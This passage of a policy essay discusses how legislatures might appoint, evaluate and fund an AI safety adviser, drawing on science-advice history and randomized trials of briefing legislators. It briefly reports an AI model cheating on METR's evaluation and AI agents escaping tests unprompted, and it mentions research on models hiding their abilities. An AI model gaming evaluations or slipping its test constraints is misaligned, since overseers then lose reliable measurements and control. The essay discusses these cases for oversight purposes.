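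Members then have to decide how much more than the average loss they would pay to avoid a disaster. Roussos points out that advisers have their own feelings about risk, which could affect their advice without anyone noticing. A cautious adviser might call 0.4% alarming and a relaxed one negligible, so it's better to give the number without an adjective.

Advisers should always give a reason for their level of confidence in a finding, and a number where possible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, ties words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that public health researchers commonly grade the strength of evidence with a system called GRADE. AI has no such settled scale. The paper also notes that the International AI Safety Report can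 use work that has not been peer-reviewed, and that its writers rely on their own judgement of such work's originality, impact, and openness about methods and limits.

An adviser may also need to assign different levels of confidence to different findings from one study. An adviser could have high confidence that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, since METR describes what it did, but very low confidence in any estimate of its time horizon in hours. In the laboratory trial, AI probably helped, but how much is very uncertain. The 85.5% figure is the probability that AI helps with a task of this kind, and an adviser would have to stop members from quoting it as the probability that AI is dangerous.

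Advisers can admit doubt without losing much trust. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* cites research in which reporting uncertainty did not reduce people's trust in findings, especially when scientists expressed it in numbers. That research involved the general public, and a legislator looking for an excuse to ignore a finding may react differently.

The adviser should also tell members what would change the finding. For METR's estimate, that would be a new test with the bugs fixed and with longer tasks, and for the trial, a larger one with current models. If 6.6% of the internet group again succeeded, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The committee can then decide whether to ask ministers to pay for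 such a trial.

Dissent among experts is hard to report fairly. In 1976, after a small outbreak of swine flu at an American army base, the head of the Centers for Disease Control phoned the members of his advisory committee and got them all to accept mass vaccination. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to a rare nervous system disease. Several committee members later admitted they had thought a pandemic unlikely, but politicians had heard only that the experts agreed.

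*COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* proposes that advisory committees publish written dissents, as US Supreme Court justices do. Politicians could pick whichever opinion suited them, and there is little evidence on how often they would. But a legislator who wants a dissenting expert can already get one from a lobbyist. With a dissent from an adviser, the legislator would at least learn how many specialists share the view and what evidence they have.

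Advisers should weigh a dissenting view by the evidence for it, not by how loudly the dissenters complain. If an expert thinks METR should have counted cheating as success, the adviser should give that view a sentence or two, since the dispute is about method and METR also calculated the result that way. But the adviser should correct an expert who claims that the laboratory trial proved AI harmless, because the researchers who ran the trial say it was too small to show that.

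### One adviser or a panel of experts

Pielke thinks it is very hard for one person to be a science arbiter or an honest broker, especially on a heated issue, because nobody knows everything relevant and everyone has biases. He would give both jobs to committees. If he is right, a single AI safety adviser is the wrong choice for the work described here, however independent the adviser is.

Bommasani has suggested that such a committee could come from NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He argues that AI has plenty of ways to produce evidence and a few to summarise it, such as the International AI Safety Report, but none for bringing scientists to agreement. He wrote before the United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI. He wants NeurIPS to try a year-round working group, a conference section for papers that help build consensus,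 and debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

His model is the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who try to agree by discussing the evidence, without voting. If they can't agree, they may describe the rival interpretations in the report. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

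The process is slow. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, and a committee that votes within days can't wait years for the next one. Bommasani also acknowledges the criticism that seeking consensus favours expected outcomes and plays down extreme ones. This is a serious drawback for AI safety, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

He also expects some researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope, and he replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy. Others will say that AI researchers are too divided, and he answers that climate scientists were too. His best reply is that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them. For instance, before the next model comes out, a working group could settle how testers should score cheating, so that neither side could later choose the method that gave the answer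 it wanted.

Industry influence is a bigger problem than Bommasani allows. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and they are well represented among its leaders and attendees. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. But NeurIPS can't replace the companies that fund it as easily as it can replace a reviewer who has a conflict. A survey of attendees would also give thousands of company employees a say on how to test their employers' products, so the organisers would need to report those employees' answers separately.

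A panel is better for questions that come up in every debate, such as which tests are reliable and what "likely" means. An adviser is better at applying the answers to a particular bill by a deadline, and members can question the adviser personally about a mistake. To make up for working alone, the adviser could send each draft to two outside specialists who usually disagree, and publish any unresolved objections. For METR's estimate, both could be machine learning researchers. For the laboratory trial, at least one should be a biologist.

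## How advisers and advisory offices are evaluated

Most advisory offices can offer only a count of their reports and some praise from users as evidence that their briefings make a difference. A few researchers have run field experiments, in which they gave advice to randomly selected politicians and compared them with the rest. Those experiments concerned child policy, veterans' benefits and tax collection, so they apply to AI safety only by analogy.

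### What an evaluator could measure

In *Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress*, Blair (2021), a former assistant director of OTA, proposes six tests and uses them to compare the bodies that advise Congress. Credible advice is authoritative, objective and independent, and advice that suits Congress is relevant, useful and timely. The tests describe sound advice well, but an office could pass most of them without affecting any bill, so an evaluator also has to look at what members and staff do with the advice.

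| Measure | Example for an AI safety adviser | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Briefings written and questions answered | Ten hasty notes count for more than one good answer |
| Reach | Share of members' offices that asked for help | Offices may ask only because the adviser offered |
| Trust across parties | Share of each party's staff who call the adviser fair | An adviser who avoids every hard question offends nobody |
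| Use of evidence | Findings that turn up in bills, reports and hearing questions | A member may quote a finding to defend a decision already made |
| Effect on law | Clauses that changed because of the advice | Many other people influence the same clause |

Output and reach are the easiest to count, so they fill most annual reports, and they can show demand. In a pilot of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, an American programme that connects researchers with legislators, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* gives the pilot's length as 230 days, so each office made about one request a month on average. But the programme's researchers acknowledged in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the pilot couldn't show whether legislators used research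 any better afterwards.

Evaluators should measure trust in an adviser separately for each party. If the parties have equal numbers of staff, and 95% of one party's staff and 45% of the other's call the adviser fair, the overall score is 70%. The score would be the same if 70% of each party's staff called the adviser fair, but the adviser would be likely to keep the job after a change of majority only in this second case.

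### Three ways to use a finding

Researchers usually divide the use of findings into three kinds, a scheme that owes much to the American sociologist Carol Weiss. In instrumental use, a finding directly shapes a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how people think about a problem, perhaps without changing any decision for years. In symbolic use, people cite it to support a position they already hold or attack one they already oppose.

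An adviser might tell a committee considering a bill on reporting serious AI incidents that AI agents have broken out of tests without anyone attacking or tricking them. The committee makes instrumental use of this finding if it then rewrites the bill's definition of "incident", which had covered only attacks by outsiders. A member who opposes the bill makes conceptual use of it if he remembers the point two years later and asks how a hospital would notice its own AI system exceeding its instructions. The bill's sponsor, who had already made up her mind, makes symbolic use of it if she cites it in a speech.

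Symbolic use has some value. A sponsor who cites accurate evidence gives her opponents something they can check, and she may drop a worse argument to make room for it. But an evaluator who counts citations will mostly find them in speeches, and will miss advice that leaves nothing to cite. For example, an adviser's best work in a year might be persuading a member's staff not to introduce a clause that no company could comply with.

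Satisfaction scores can mislead in a different way, because staff tend to like people who reply quickly and agree with them. NAPA's interviewees wanted firm recommendations, so an adviser who properly declined to give any could get lower marks. Offices that stopped consulting the adviser after one bad answer may also ignore the questionnaire.

Votes are a poor measure of an adviser's work. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican who chaired the House science committee and had voted against closing OTA, warned against using them this way in the House Committee on Science's *Scientific and Technical Advice for the U.S. Congress* (2006), the record of a hearing. He thought much of the grief over OTA was about Congress's decisions, not the advice it got. The most dangerous fallacy in Washington, he said, was "If you knew what I know, you would think like I think." An evaluation that counted every vote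 for AI regulation as a success would commit that fallacy and give the other party good reason to abolish the post.

### What users and reviewers thought of the offices

Congress closed OTA in 1995 even though its members and staff had rated it highly. In 1990, half of the congressional staff who responded to a survey called it very useful and none called it "not useful", according to The New Republic. In 1993, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two think tanks with different political leanings, concluded that members of both parties considered it highly credible.

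The survey may have been accurate. Staff answered it, but members vote on budgets, and many of the members who voted in 1995 had arrived after 1990. It is also easy to call a free service useful. A better question would be what users would give up to keep the service.

Economists have measured how much politicians will give up for research findings. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) gave 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. The officials could give up some of their tickets to learn the result of a study of early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, by the researchers' rough conversion. A legislature could similarly ask each committee how much of its own staff budget it would give up to keep the adviser. The answers would probably be less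 favourable than satisfaction scores and better predict whether the adviser is kept.

Outside reviewers can find faults that users miss. Congress asked for an external review of GAO's first technology assessment, which was about biometrics at the border. According to the House Committee on Science, the reviewers thought GAO had done a "very good job" for an agency with little time and no experience of such work. They also found that too few of its staff had the broad scientific knowledge needed to evaluate policy options. That criticism identified a specific problem GAO could fix, which a score of four out of five would not have done. The review couldn't show whether the assessment had helped anyone in Congress.

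Interviews are better at revealing what legislators want than what works. The legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* all thought that independent research bodies, such as the California Health Benefits Review Program, which analyses health insurance bills for the legislature, were the most effective and practical way to get more evidence into health policy. They also liked the idea of policy fellowships. But, like NAPA's interviewees, they were probably keener on research than most, and interview studies like this don't require anyone to compare bills that got help with bills that didn't.

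Fellowship programmes often publish where their former fellows work. This shows whether a programme supplies people to government, but not whether the offices that hosted them wrote better bills. Comparing offices that had a fellow with offices that didn't would not settle that question either, because the two groups differ from the start. If several offices were willing to host a fellow, and the fellow was willing to work in any of them, the programme could choose the office by lottery and, a year later, compare the offices that won with those that lost. State fellowships like California's could do the same.

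Before POST expanded its Thematic Research Leads, committees in the first three policy areas had an academic to call on and others didn't, which gave POST a chance to compare the two groups. The comparison would be imperfect unless POST had picked the first three areas at random. POST's notes, and the studies that TAB writes for the Bundestag, are even harder to evaluate because every member can read them, which leaves no comparison group.

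When a legislature closes a body, researchers can sometimes compare results with and without it. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) examines an American state legislature that abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs, which had held hearings and worked with the state's veterans department. The study measures how often legislators co-sponsored bills, which means publicly adding their names to them. The median House member co-sponsored 12.5% of bills about veterans in the last two-year assembly with the committee and 4.7% in the next. The Senate's figure fell from 15.9% to 10.5%.

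Support for other bills didn't fall in the same way, and the legislature had closed the committee during a wider reorganisation unrelated to veterans. Zelizer therefore thinks signatures fell because members had lost a source of information. That is plausible, but they had also lost a group of colleagues whose job was to promote the subject, and that could have reduced the number of signatures too.

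### A trial in Congress

The closest thing to a test of a legislative science adviser was a 2019 trial in the US Congress. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. In the first, a staff member from the Research-to-Policy Collaboration met each office to find out what it needed to know about child and family policy. The programme then matched the office with a small team of researchers it had trained and arranged a meeting. Offices could then ask for briefs, testimony or comments on a draft bill. The second group got only publicly available research materials.

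Staff in the first group later valued research 7% more as a way of understanding issues (conceptual use). The groups did not clearly differ in how much they valued research for making a decision or winning an argument. With three separate tests, at least one will cross the usual significance threshold by chance about 14% of the time, so the one positive result isn't conclusive.

The team also read the bills that the offices introduced in the six months after the programme began. Of these 2,029 bills, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those contained some language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices with researchers introduced a bill about children and families that contained such language. The two groups were equally likely to introduce bills about children and families in general, so the programme seems to have changed the content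 of the bills rather than their number.

"23.30% more" could mean a difference in percentage points or a relative difference. About 65% of all the offices introduced such a bill. If the groups were equal in size, a percentage-point difference implies rates of roughly 77% and 54%, a gap that would occur by chance less than one time in 50. A relative difference implies rates of roughly 72% and 58%, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in six.

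The definition of research language matters even more for AI safety, because it included calls for new research as well as references to studies and statistics. By that standard, a bill that postponed all AI rules until a two-year study was finished would count as using evidence. Crowley and Scott (2023) later stressed in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* that the kind of research term in a bill matters as well as its presence. Long, Green and colleagues, who tested a new survey on 80 congressional staff, warn in *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence* that methods of coding bills may also differ by subject. Anyone evaluating an AI adviser would need a new coding scheme.

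*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that measured state legislators' use of research in public discourse. Public statements are plentiful and easy to collect, but relying on them biases an evaluation towards symbolic use, which is most common there.

The trial in Congress shows why an evaluation needs a comparison group. It also randomly assigned 226 researchers to receive either the programme's support or a standard training course. Contact with policymakers fell significantly during the trial among researchers who took the standard course, but not among those who received the support. Someone who had followed only the supported researchers would have seen no improvement and concluded that the programme had failed.

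An evaluation without a comparison group can also overstate an effect. In Texas, researchers who trained to work with legislators rated their own understanding of how policymakers define evidence at 3.36 beforehand and 4.25 afterwards, according to *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*. People who have just finished a course usually feel they have learned something, so the higher rating may not reflect better understanding.

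The comparison is encouraging for a permanent adviser because both groups of offices had documents, and only one also had people to consult. But the programme had a large pool of researchers to draw on, the offices had agreed to take part, and the team that ran the programme also evaluated it. Six months is also too short to tell whether an office would keep calling once the novelty had worn off.

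### Briefings on sixteen bills

Zelizer tested something more like an adviser's daily work in the same state legislature that had closed its veterans committee. As a staff member of the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators, Zelizer met privately with 76 members of the House. The Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise* includes Zelizer's description of the meetings.

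Each legislator got a briefing on four randomly chosen bills from a set of 16 about veterans. The briefing came with a one-page report on the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. One report described a rule that counted military training courses towards a limit on credit hours, so students who took them could lose a state scholarship early. The caucus told legislators that it had not endorsed any of the bills. Every legislator agreed to a meeting, and 74 of the 76 meetings took place in person.

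Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about in a briefing and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated that a briefing raised the co-sponsorship rate by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 8.4. The increase was about the same for bills that reached the House floor as for bills that didn't. Every member presumably knew about the bills that reached the floor, so the briefings probably did more than tell legislators that a bill existed.

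The extra support came from legislators who already tended to co-sponsor the same bills as the sponsor. Those with little in common with the sponsor hardly responded. Even an accurate briefing on an AI safety bill could therefore widen the gap between members by persuading only those who were already sympathetic. In a separate experiment, however, Zelizer found that group discussions in the caucus increased support most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. An adviser on AI safety might therefore do better to brief members of both parties together.

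One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings criticized it. Among legislators who had not heard about it in a briefing, 93% voted for the bill, and the rate was about 17 percentage points lower among those who had. Zelizer finds this reassuring because it suggests that legislators care whether a bill is good. But the sponsor corrected the error after the briefings and before the vote, so some legislators may have voted against the bill because of an error that had already been fixed.

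This case involves only one bill, chosen after the event, so it is weak evidence. It does suggest that an evaluation should check whether advice was still correct when members used it. An adviser on AI who doesn't correct old briefings could do harm with a statement that was true when he made it.

The effect may also depend on who does the briefing. In a second round, an advocate from a veterans' interest group briefed some of the legislators instead, and seems to have had little effect. This supports using advisers who have no side to promote. But hardly anyone in a state legislature wants to be seen opposing veterans, and a member facing pressure from both AI companies and campaign groups might be much harder to persuade with one page of facts.

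### Mayors and reminder letters

The largest of these experiments tested advice to people who could act on it by themselves. In late 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention and invited them to a session on raising tax revenue. Although mayors are politicians, they run the executive side of local government, so their job differs from a legislator's. An instructor spent 45 minutes, including questions, explaining what several trials had found about letters reminding people to pay their taxes, and the mayors left with a short printed summary.

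Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81% of them. About 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group used reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was closer to 4 points. The smaller figure matters more to a legislature deciding whether to create a post, because some members will never call the adviser. The estimate for those who attended is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points.

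Hjort and colleagues admit that some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well without the research. They also chose an easy policy, since the letters are cheap and uncontroversial and several trials had shown that they work. Few AI safety measures have evidence like that. A persuaded legislator also has only one vote among hundreds and can't order a policy the way a mayor can order the letters.

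The result slightly weakens the case for a permanent adviser, because if one session can still affect policy more than a year later, a legislature might get much of the benefit from an annual seminar. That would be reasonable for taxes, where a good study from 2013 was still useful in 2016. The case for a permanent adviser is stronger for AI, because members would need a seminar every few months and someone to explain what had changed in between.

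The lottery experiment gives another reason to have a human adviser. The officials paid only 9% more for large studies than for small ones. When they revised their beliefs, they gave sample size less weight than statistical theory would justify, and about a quarter didn't revise their beliefs at all. People who underrate sample size need someone to tell them when a trial is too small to support their conclusions.

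### A way to evaluate an AI safety adviser

Suppose a chamber with 20 committees appoints an adviser with a small staff. The office can't serve every committee well at first, so the chamber could draw lots to decide the order in which they join. Five committees would join at the start and five more every six months. At each stage, an evaluator would compare the committees that had joined with those still waiting. All 20 would have the adviser within 18 months, so it would be easier to persuade committee chairs to accept this than a trial in which half of them get nothing. If another AI incident like the Hugging Face attack happened during the rollout, it would affect both groups.

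The evaluator should publish the main outcome measure and the method of analysis before the first committee joins. Otherwise, with output, reach, trust and a dozen other measures to choose from, the adviser's supporters will be able to pick one that improved and present it as evidence of success.

A good main outcome would be the score on a test that every committee can take, whether or not it has an AI bill that year. Every six months, the staff of all 20 committees would get the same invented bill with ten mistakes. One clause might require a test that no laboratory knows how to run. Another might set a computing threshold in the wrong unit, or define an incident so narrowly that an agent escaping by itself wouldn't count. Staff would have three days to find the mistakes and could ask anyone for help, including the adviser if their committee had joined. The score would be the number they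 found. To prevent coaching, the adviser shouldn't see the bills in advance.

The second outcome should be how well real bills match their sponsors' aims. Two engineers and a lawyer would receive the text of each AI bill, without the sponsor's name, the committee or the date, and the sponsor's description of what the bill was meant to do. They would decide whether the bill covered each of 12 invented scenarios, such as a leaked model or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The bill would lose a mark for each scenario where the text didn't match the sponsor's stated aim. A weak bill that did exactly what its sponsor wanted would get full marks, so the scoring would favour neither side.

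The scorers won't be completely blind, because they can tell roughly when a bill was written if it names a recent model, and later bills are more likely to come from committees that have the adviser. The evaluator could ask the scorers to guess whether each bill came from a committee that had the adviser, and report how often they were right. If they did much better than chance, readers should trust the scores less. Scoring introduced bills also misses the bad ones that the adviser persuaded someone not to introduce, which is another reason to make the invented bill the main test.

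The adviser's own accuracy is easier to check and needs no comparison group. Suppose that over two years the adviser gives 50 events an 80% chance of happening. About 40 of them should happen. Anything from 34 to 46 could be ordinary luck if the forecasts are independent, but 30 would mean that the adviser was overconfident. Outside specialists could also review a random sample of old briefings and distinguish statements that were wrong when written from those that newer models have made out of date.

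### How small numbers limit the answer

Legislatures have few offices, so an experiment in one can reliably detect only a large effect from advisers. Suppose 50 offices have access to an adviser and 50 don't, and that 20% of offices would produce a technically sound AI bill without help. Using the usual two-sided 5% significance threshold, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting the adviser's effect only if it raised that share to about 45%, or from ten of the 50 advised offices to 22 or 23.

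A trial of that size would have only about a one in five chance of detecting an increase in the rate from 20% to 30%, which would make an adviser well worth having. Detecting it reliably would take about 293 offices in each group, or 586 in total, and Congress has only 535 members. A trial could therefore easily find "no significant effect" for a good adviser, and opponents of the post would quote that result.

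An adviser's effect is much harder to detect with only 20 committees. If the evaluator split them into two groups of ten and recorded only whether each committee produced a sound bill, the share that did would have to rise from 20% without an adviser to about 80% with one for the effect to be reliably detectable. The test with ten planted mistakes helps because a score from zero to ten contains more information than a yes or no. Testing every committee before the adviser arrives also helps, because the evaluator can then measure improvement and adjust for some committees having been better from the start.

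Another solution is to randomise the advice instead of the people. Zelizer randomly chose four bills for each of 76 legislators and got 1,216 pairs of a legislator and a bill, enough to detect an increase of 5 points. An adviser on AI could answer every question members ask and choose at random which bills to brief them on without being asked, so nobody would lose a service they had requested.

Some members would decline those briefings, so the trial would need a larger sample. If only 40% accept, an effect of 10 points on those who do shrinks to an average of 4 points across everyone offered a briefing. The sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the trial would have to be more than six times as large as if everyone accepted.

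### When one adviser serves everyone

Legislators talk to each other, which helps the legislature but makes a briefing's effect harder to measure in an experiment. Most members of the House that Zelizer studied share an office suite with a colleague. Over two rounds of briefings, members briefed on a bill became 4.5 percentage points more likely to co-sponsor it, and unbriefed members whose officemate was briefed became 3.5 points more likely. About 79% of the effect therefore passed to officemates, though both estimates are uncertain enough that the true share could be far lower.

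Zelizer estimated an increase of 11.8 points when both officemates had a briefing on the same bill, and concluded that hearing something twice has an extra effect. This conclusion is less secure, because the extra effect appears only after adjusting for which bills and legislators were in each group, and the group with two briefings had only 88 cases. In the unadjusted figures, legislators co-sponsored about 20% of the bills whether they, their officemate or both had been briefed, and 10% when neither had.

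Spillover makes an adviser look less useful than they are. Suppose an adviser improves a committee's score by 10 points, and 79% of that improvement reaches the committees still waiting for an adviser, through shared members or staff who eat lunch together. The evaluator would find a difference of about 2 points. The share passing between committees should be smaller than the share passing between officemates, who are often friends from neighbouring districts. But even at 40%, the measured difference would be 6 points, and the trial would need almost three times as many committees to detect it as it would without spillover.

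The evaluator can reduce the spread of briefings to waiting committees by having committees that share many members join at the same time. Asking the waiting committees' staff whether they have seen any of the adviser's briefings would also help. Forbidding members to share briefings would defeat the adviser's purpose, which is to spread good information.

If the adviser serves every member from the first day, there is no comparison group of members without an adviser. An evaluator could still score AI bills from before and after the appointment, and do the same for bills on another technical subject that the adviser doesn't cover, such as gene editing. A larger improvement in the AI bills would be some evidence that the adviser had helped. This evidence would be weaker than that from a randomised trial, because AI bills might have improved anyway as members got used to the subject.

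An evaluation in one legislature also can't separate the effect of the post from the effect of the person who holds it. If the adviser is unusually good or bad, the results will reflect that as much as the design of the job. Zelizer's first round has the same weakness, since one person gave all the briefings.

Evaluators could get around both problems by running a trial across American states, because a legislator in Ohio is unlikely to learn much from an adviser in Oregon. Suppose 20 states each agreed to appoint an AI safety adviser, and a lottery decided which ten would start a year before the others. At this year's rate of about 28 AI bills per state, evaluators would have about 560 bills to score. Bills from the same state tend to resemble each other, so with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the 560 would provide as much information as about 150 independent bills. That would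 be enough to detect a rise in the share of sound bills from 20% to about 41%. This is only slightly better than the trial with 100 offices, but it would test ten advisers at once, so no single talented person could account for the result.

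## When the adviser also allocates research funding

None of the people who briefed legislators in those experiments had research money to give out, but some advisers do. In a dual role, one person or body both advises on scientific evidence and allocates research funding. This creates conflicts of interest that selling shares or waiting before taking a company job won't remove, because the conflicts come from the public job itself.

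The known cases involve advisers who serve governments, but a legislature could create a dual role by giving its adviser a fund to fill gaps in the evidence, or by appointing the head of a research funder as its adviser.

### Four conflicts in one job

Suppose a parliament appoints an AI safety adviser and puts her in charge of a £20 million research fund. Even if she is honest and nobody tries to bribe or threaten her, she has four conflicts of interest.

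Each year, members ask the adviser how much the country should spend on AI safety research, a question that affects her own budget. She took the job because she thinks the subject is neglected, and she turns down good proposals every month for lack of money, so she sincerely answers "more". She may be right, but members can't tell how much her answer reflects the evidence and how much it reflects her running a fund that could always use more money.

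The adviser also has to judge research that she chose to fund. Say she gave £400,000 to a team developing a test for whether an AI model is hiding its abilities, and two years later a committee asks whether the law should require that test. She has already decided that the project was promising and defended the grant to auditors. If the test has a basic flaw, she missed it when she approved the grant. Most people in her position would give this team a little more benefit of the doubt than strangers.

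Her programme will also affect which questions she thinks are important. If she funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, she will hear about new alignment results months before they are published. She will know much less about AI-assisted fraud. If a member asks her what to worry about most, she will probably talk about alignment, and her examples will be better than those she has for other risks. Every adviser has a specialism, but running the fund keeps deepening hers and lets her pay other people to share it.

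The last conflict affects the researchers the adviser funds. A scientist whose grant ends in March may think her latest briefing is wrong. He wants to apply again, so he decides the mistake is minor and says nothing. She never threatened him and may take his silence for agreement, so her own integrity can't solve this problem.

### How Ireland merged the two posts

Ireland's chief scientific adviser served the Government, so the case applies to a legislature only by analogy. The Government set up the adviser's office in 2004. Patrick Cunningham, a professor of animal genetics at Trinity College Dublin, held the post until his contract ended in August 2012. Ahlstrom reports in *Merging of science roles could mean conflict of interest* that Cunningham wrote position papers on subjects such as stem cells, global warming and GM crops, and gave ministers formal advice on his own initiative.

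On Friday 26 October 2012, Richard Bruton, Ireland's minister for jobs, enterprise and innovation, announced that he would abolish the office and give its function to Mark Ferguson, the director general of Science Foundation Ireland (SFI), the country's main research funder. Bruton called the decision part of a "wider drive for reform and greater efficiency" in his department. This was a serious reason, because Ireland was still dealing with the 2008 financial crash. But he made the announcement late in the afternoon before a bank holiday weekend, and some researchers heard of it only when asked for a comment, Research Professional News reported.

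Cunningham called the decision "pragmatic" given the state of the public finances, but he would have preferred an independent office. He also doubted that Ferguson would have time for the work. SFI allocated about €150 million a year, and Cunningham thought its head would have to do the adviser's analysis "on the fly".

Nicholas Canny, a member of the European Research Council's scientific council, thought Ferguson's qualifications made him "eminently suited" to the adviser's job, but saw no possibility that Irish researchers would accept his advice as impartial while he ran Science Foundation Ireland (SFI). Stephen Sullivan of the Irish Stem Cell Foundation compared the arrangement to making a bank executive the financial regulator and called on scientists to protest outside Government Buildings.

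James McInerney, a biologist at the university in Maynooth, objected that "a person holding the purse strings to science" was now advising the Government on how to fund it, according to The Journal's *Scientists warn of potential conflict of interest at Government science body*. Eighteen medical research charities also joined the dispute, according to the Irish Examiner's *Advisory role for SFI chief raises fears*.

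Stefano Sanvito of Trinity College predicted that Ireland would end up with no chief scientific adviser. He said that if the Government wanted to save money, it could give the job to the Royal Irish Academy, the country's leading academic body. The academy's president, Luke Drury, said it would be "delighted" but would need more resources. The academy later became the most prominent critic of the dual role, but it had an interest in the matter because it had offered to do the job.

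SFI's policy director, Graham Love, said in its defence that he was "struggling" to think of an example of a conflict, because an independent panel of international scientists decided which projects SFI supported. Speaking to The Journal, he accepted that a conflict could arise and said SFI would have to be sensible about how it operated. The panels were a good answer to the suspicion that Ferguson might favour particular scientists, but they didn't address McInerney's objection, because scientists who compare grant proposals don't decide how much money SFI should get.

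### Nine years of the combined role

In early 2013, a sentence describing the office as a source of "independent, expert advice" for the Government was removed from the adviser's website. According to The Journal's *Chief Scientific Adviser's dual role should be separated 'to protect independence'*, it was replaced with a statement by Ferguson about advancing science as part of Irish culture, which did not mention independence or science policy.

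The angriest dispute of Ferguson's time was about SFI's grants. In 2012 a government panel had recommended putting most competitive research money into 14 areas with the potential to create jobs. Asaf (2026) recalls in *Has Ireland's research prioritisation agenda gone too far again?* that three years later more than 900 scientists signed an open letter against this "short-sighted drive for commercialisable research". Seamus Martin, one of the organisers, studied how cells die. He told Asaf that he had largely neglected the subject for five or six years to work on skin inflammation, which was easier to get funded.

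A government would normally ask its chief scientific adviser whether such a policy was neglecting basic science, but Ireland's adviser was running the policy. Bruton's department commissioned an independent review instead. In 2015 the reviewers called the priorities "timely and appropriate" in an economic crisis, but warned that scarce funding outside them could leave Ireland unable to respond to unforeseen opportunities. The review was a sensible way around the conflict of interest, though an independent adviser could have done this kind of work.

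The open letter is evidence that researchers will criticise their funder, at least in a group of 900. Doing so alone may be harder. One established professor, who has had money from Irish research agencies, described the policy's effects to Asaf but did not want to be named. She said she had kept her laboratory going because she "bent to the system". She may have had other reasons for staying anonymous, so her case is only weak evidence that a dual role could make researchers reluctant to speak out.

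During the pandemic, Ferguson had no formal role in the National Public Health Emergency Team, which advised the Irish Government on Covid-19. He belonged to one of its research subgroups and spoke informally to officials. His British counterpart, Patrick Vallance, led the equivalent committee. Ferguson's limited role fits Cunningham's warning about time, although ministers may have preferred to hear from other scientists.

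In the summer of 2021 SFI advertised for Ferguson's successor at a salary of €200,000, and told candidates that the Government might also make whoever got the job its adviser, for no extra pay. Mary Canning, the new president of the Royal Irish Academy, objected in *Chief Scientific Advisor needs to be independent* (2021). She wanted to protect the adviser's independence and avoid any appearance of prioritising some areas of science or lobbying for research funding.

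A spokesperson for the department then in charge of research replied that the Government had abolished the "substantive post" in 2012 and given Ferguson the title without pay. By this account, only the adviser's title remained, much as Sanvito had predicted.

Later that autumn the minister for research, Simon Harris, told the Government that he planned to "decouple" the two roles, according to The Journal's *Chief Scientific Adviser's dual role to be 'decoupled' following concerns over independence*. He said the arrangement belonged to "a particular context nearly a decade ago" and that Ireland had lessons to learn from its own and other countries' experience since. He did not accuse Ferguson of giving bad advice. In March 2023 The Irish Times reported Harris's plan for an independent adviser who would chair a national forum of scientists. The forum would have an annual work programme and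 an evaluation after three years. The Government appointed Aoife McLysaght, a geneticist at Trinity College, in 2024.

Throughout the dispute, critics argued that the dual role could distort advice, but none is known to have identified a case in which SFI's interests changed Ferguson's advice. In Asaf's account, critics had claimed only a "potential" conflict, and Ferguson defended the funding priorities rather than the dual role. The lack of an example is weak evidence that the advice was sound, because outsiders can check little of what is said in informal conversations with officials. The better-supported complaints are that Ireland got less advice than before and that many scientists didn't trust the arrangement.

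### AISI's grants and its advice

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advises ministers and pays for outside research. Its website lists informing policymakers and grant funding among its main tasks. AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office since the summer of 2026, when Burnham abolished its former department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

The AI Security Institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, fewer than one in 13.

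AISI has also run smaller programmes, including a £5 million Challenge Fund (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). Ministers had expected a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but AISI announced on the programme's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*).

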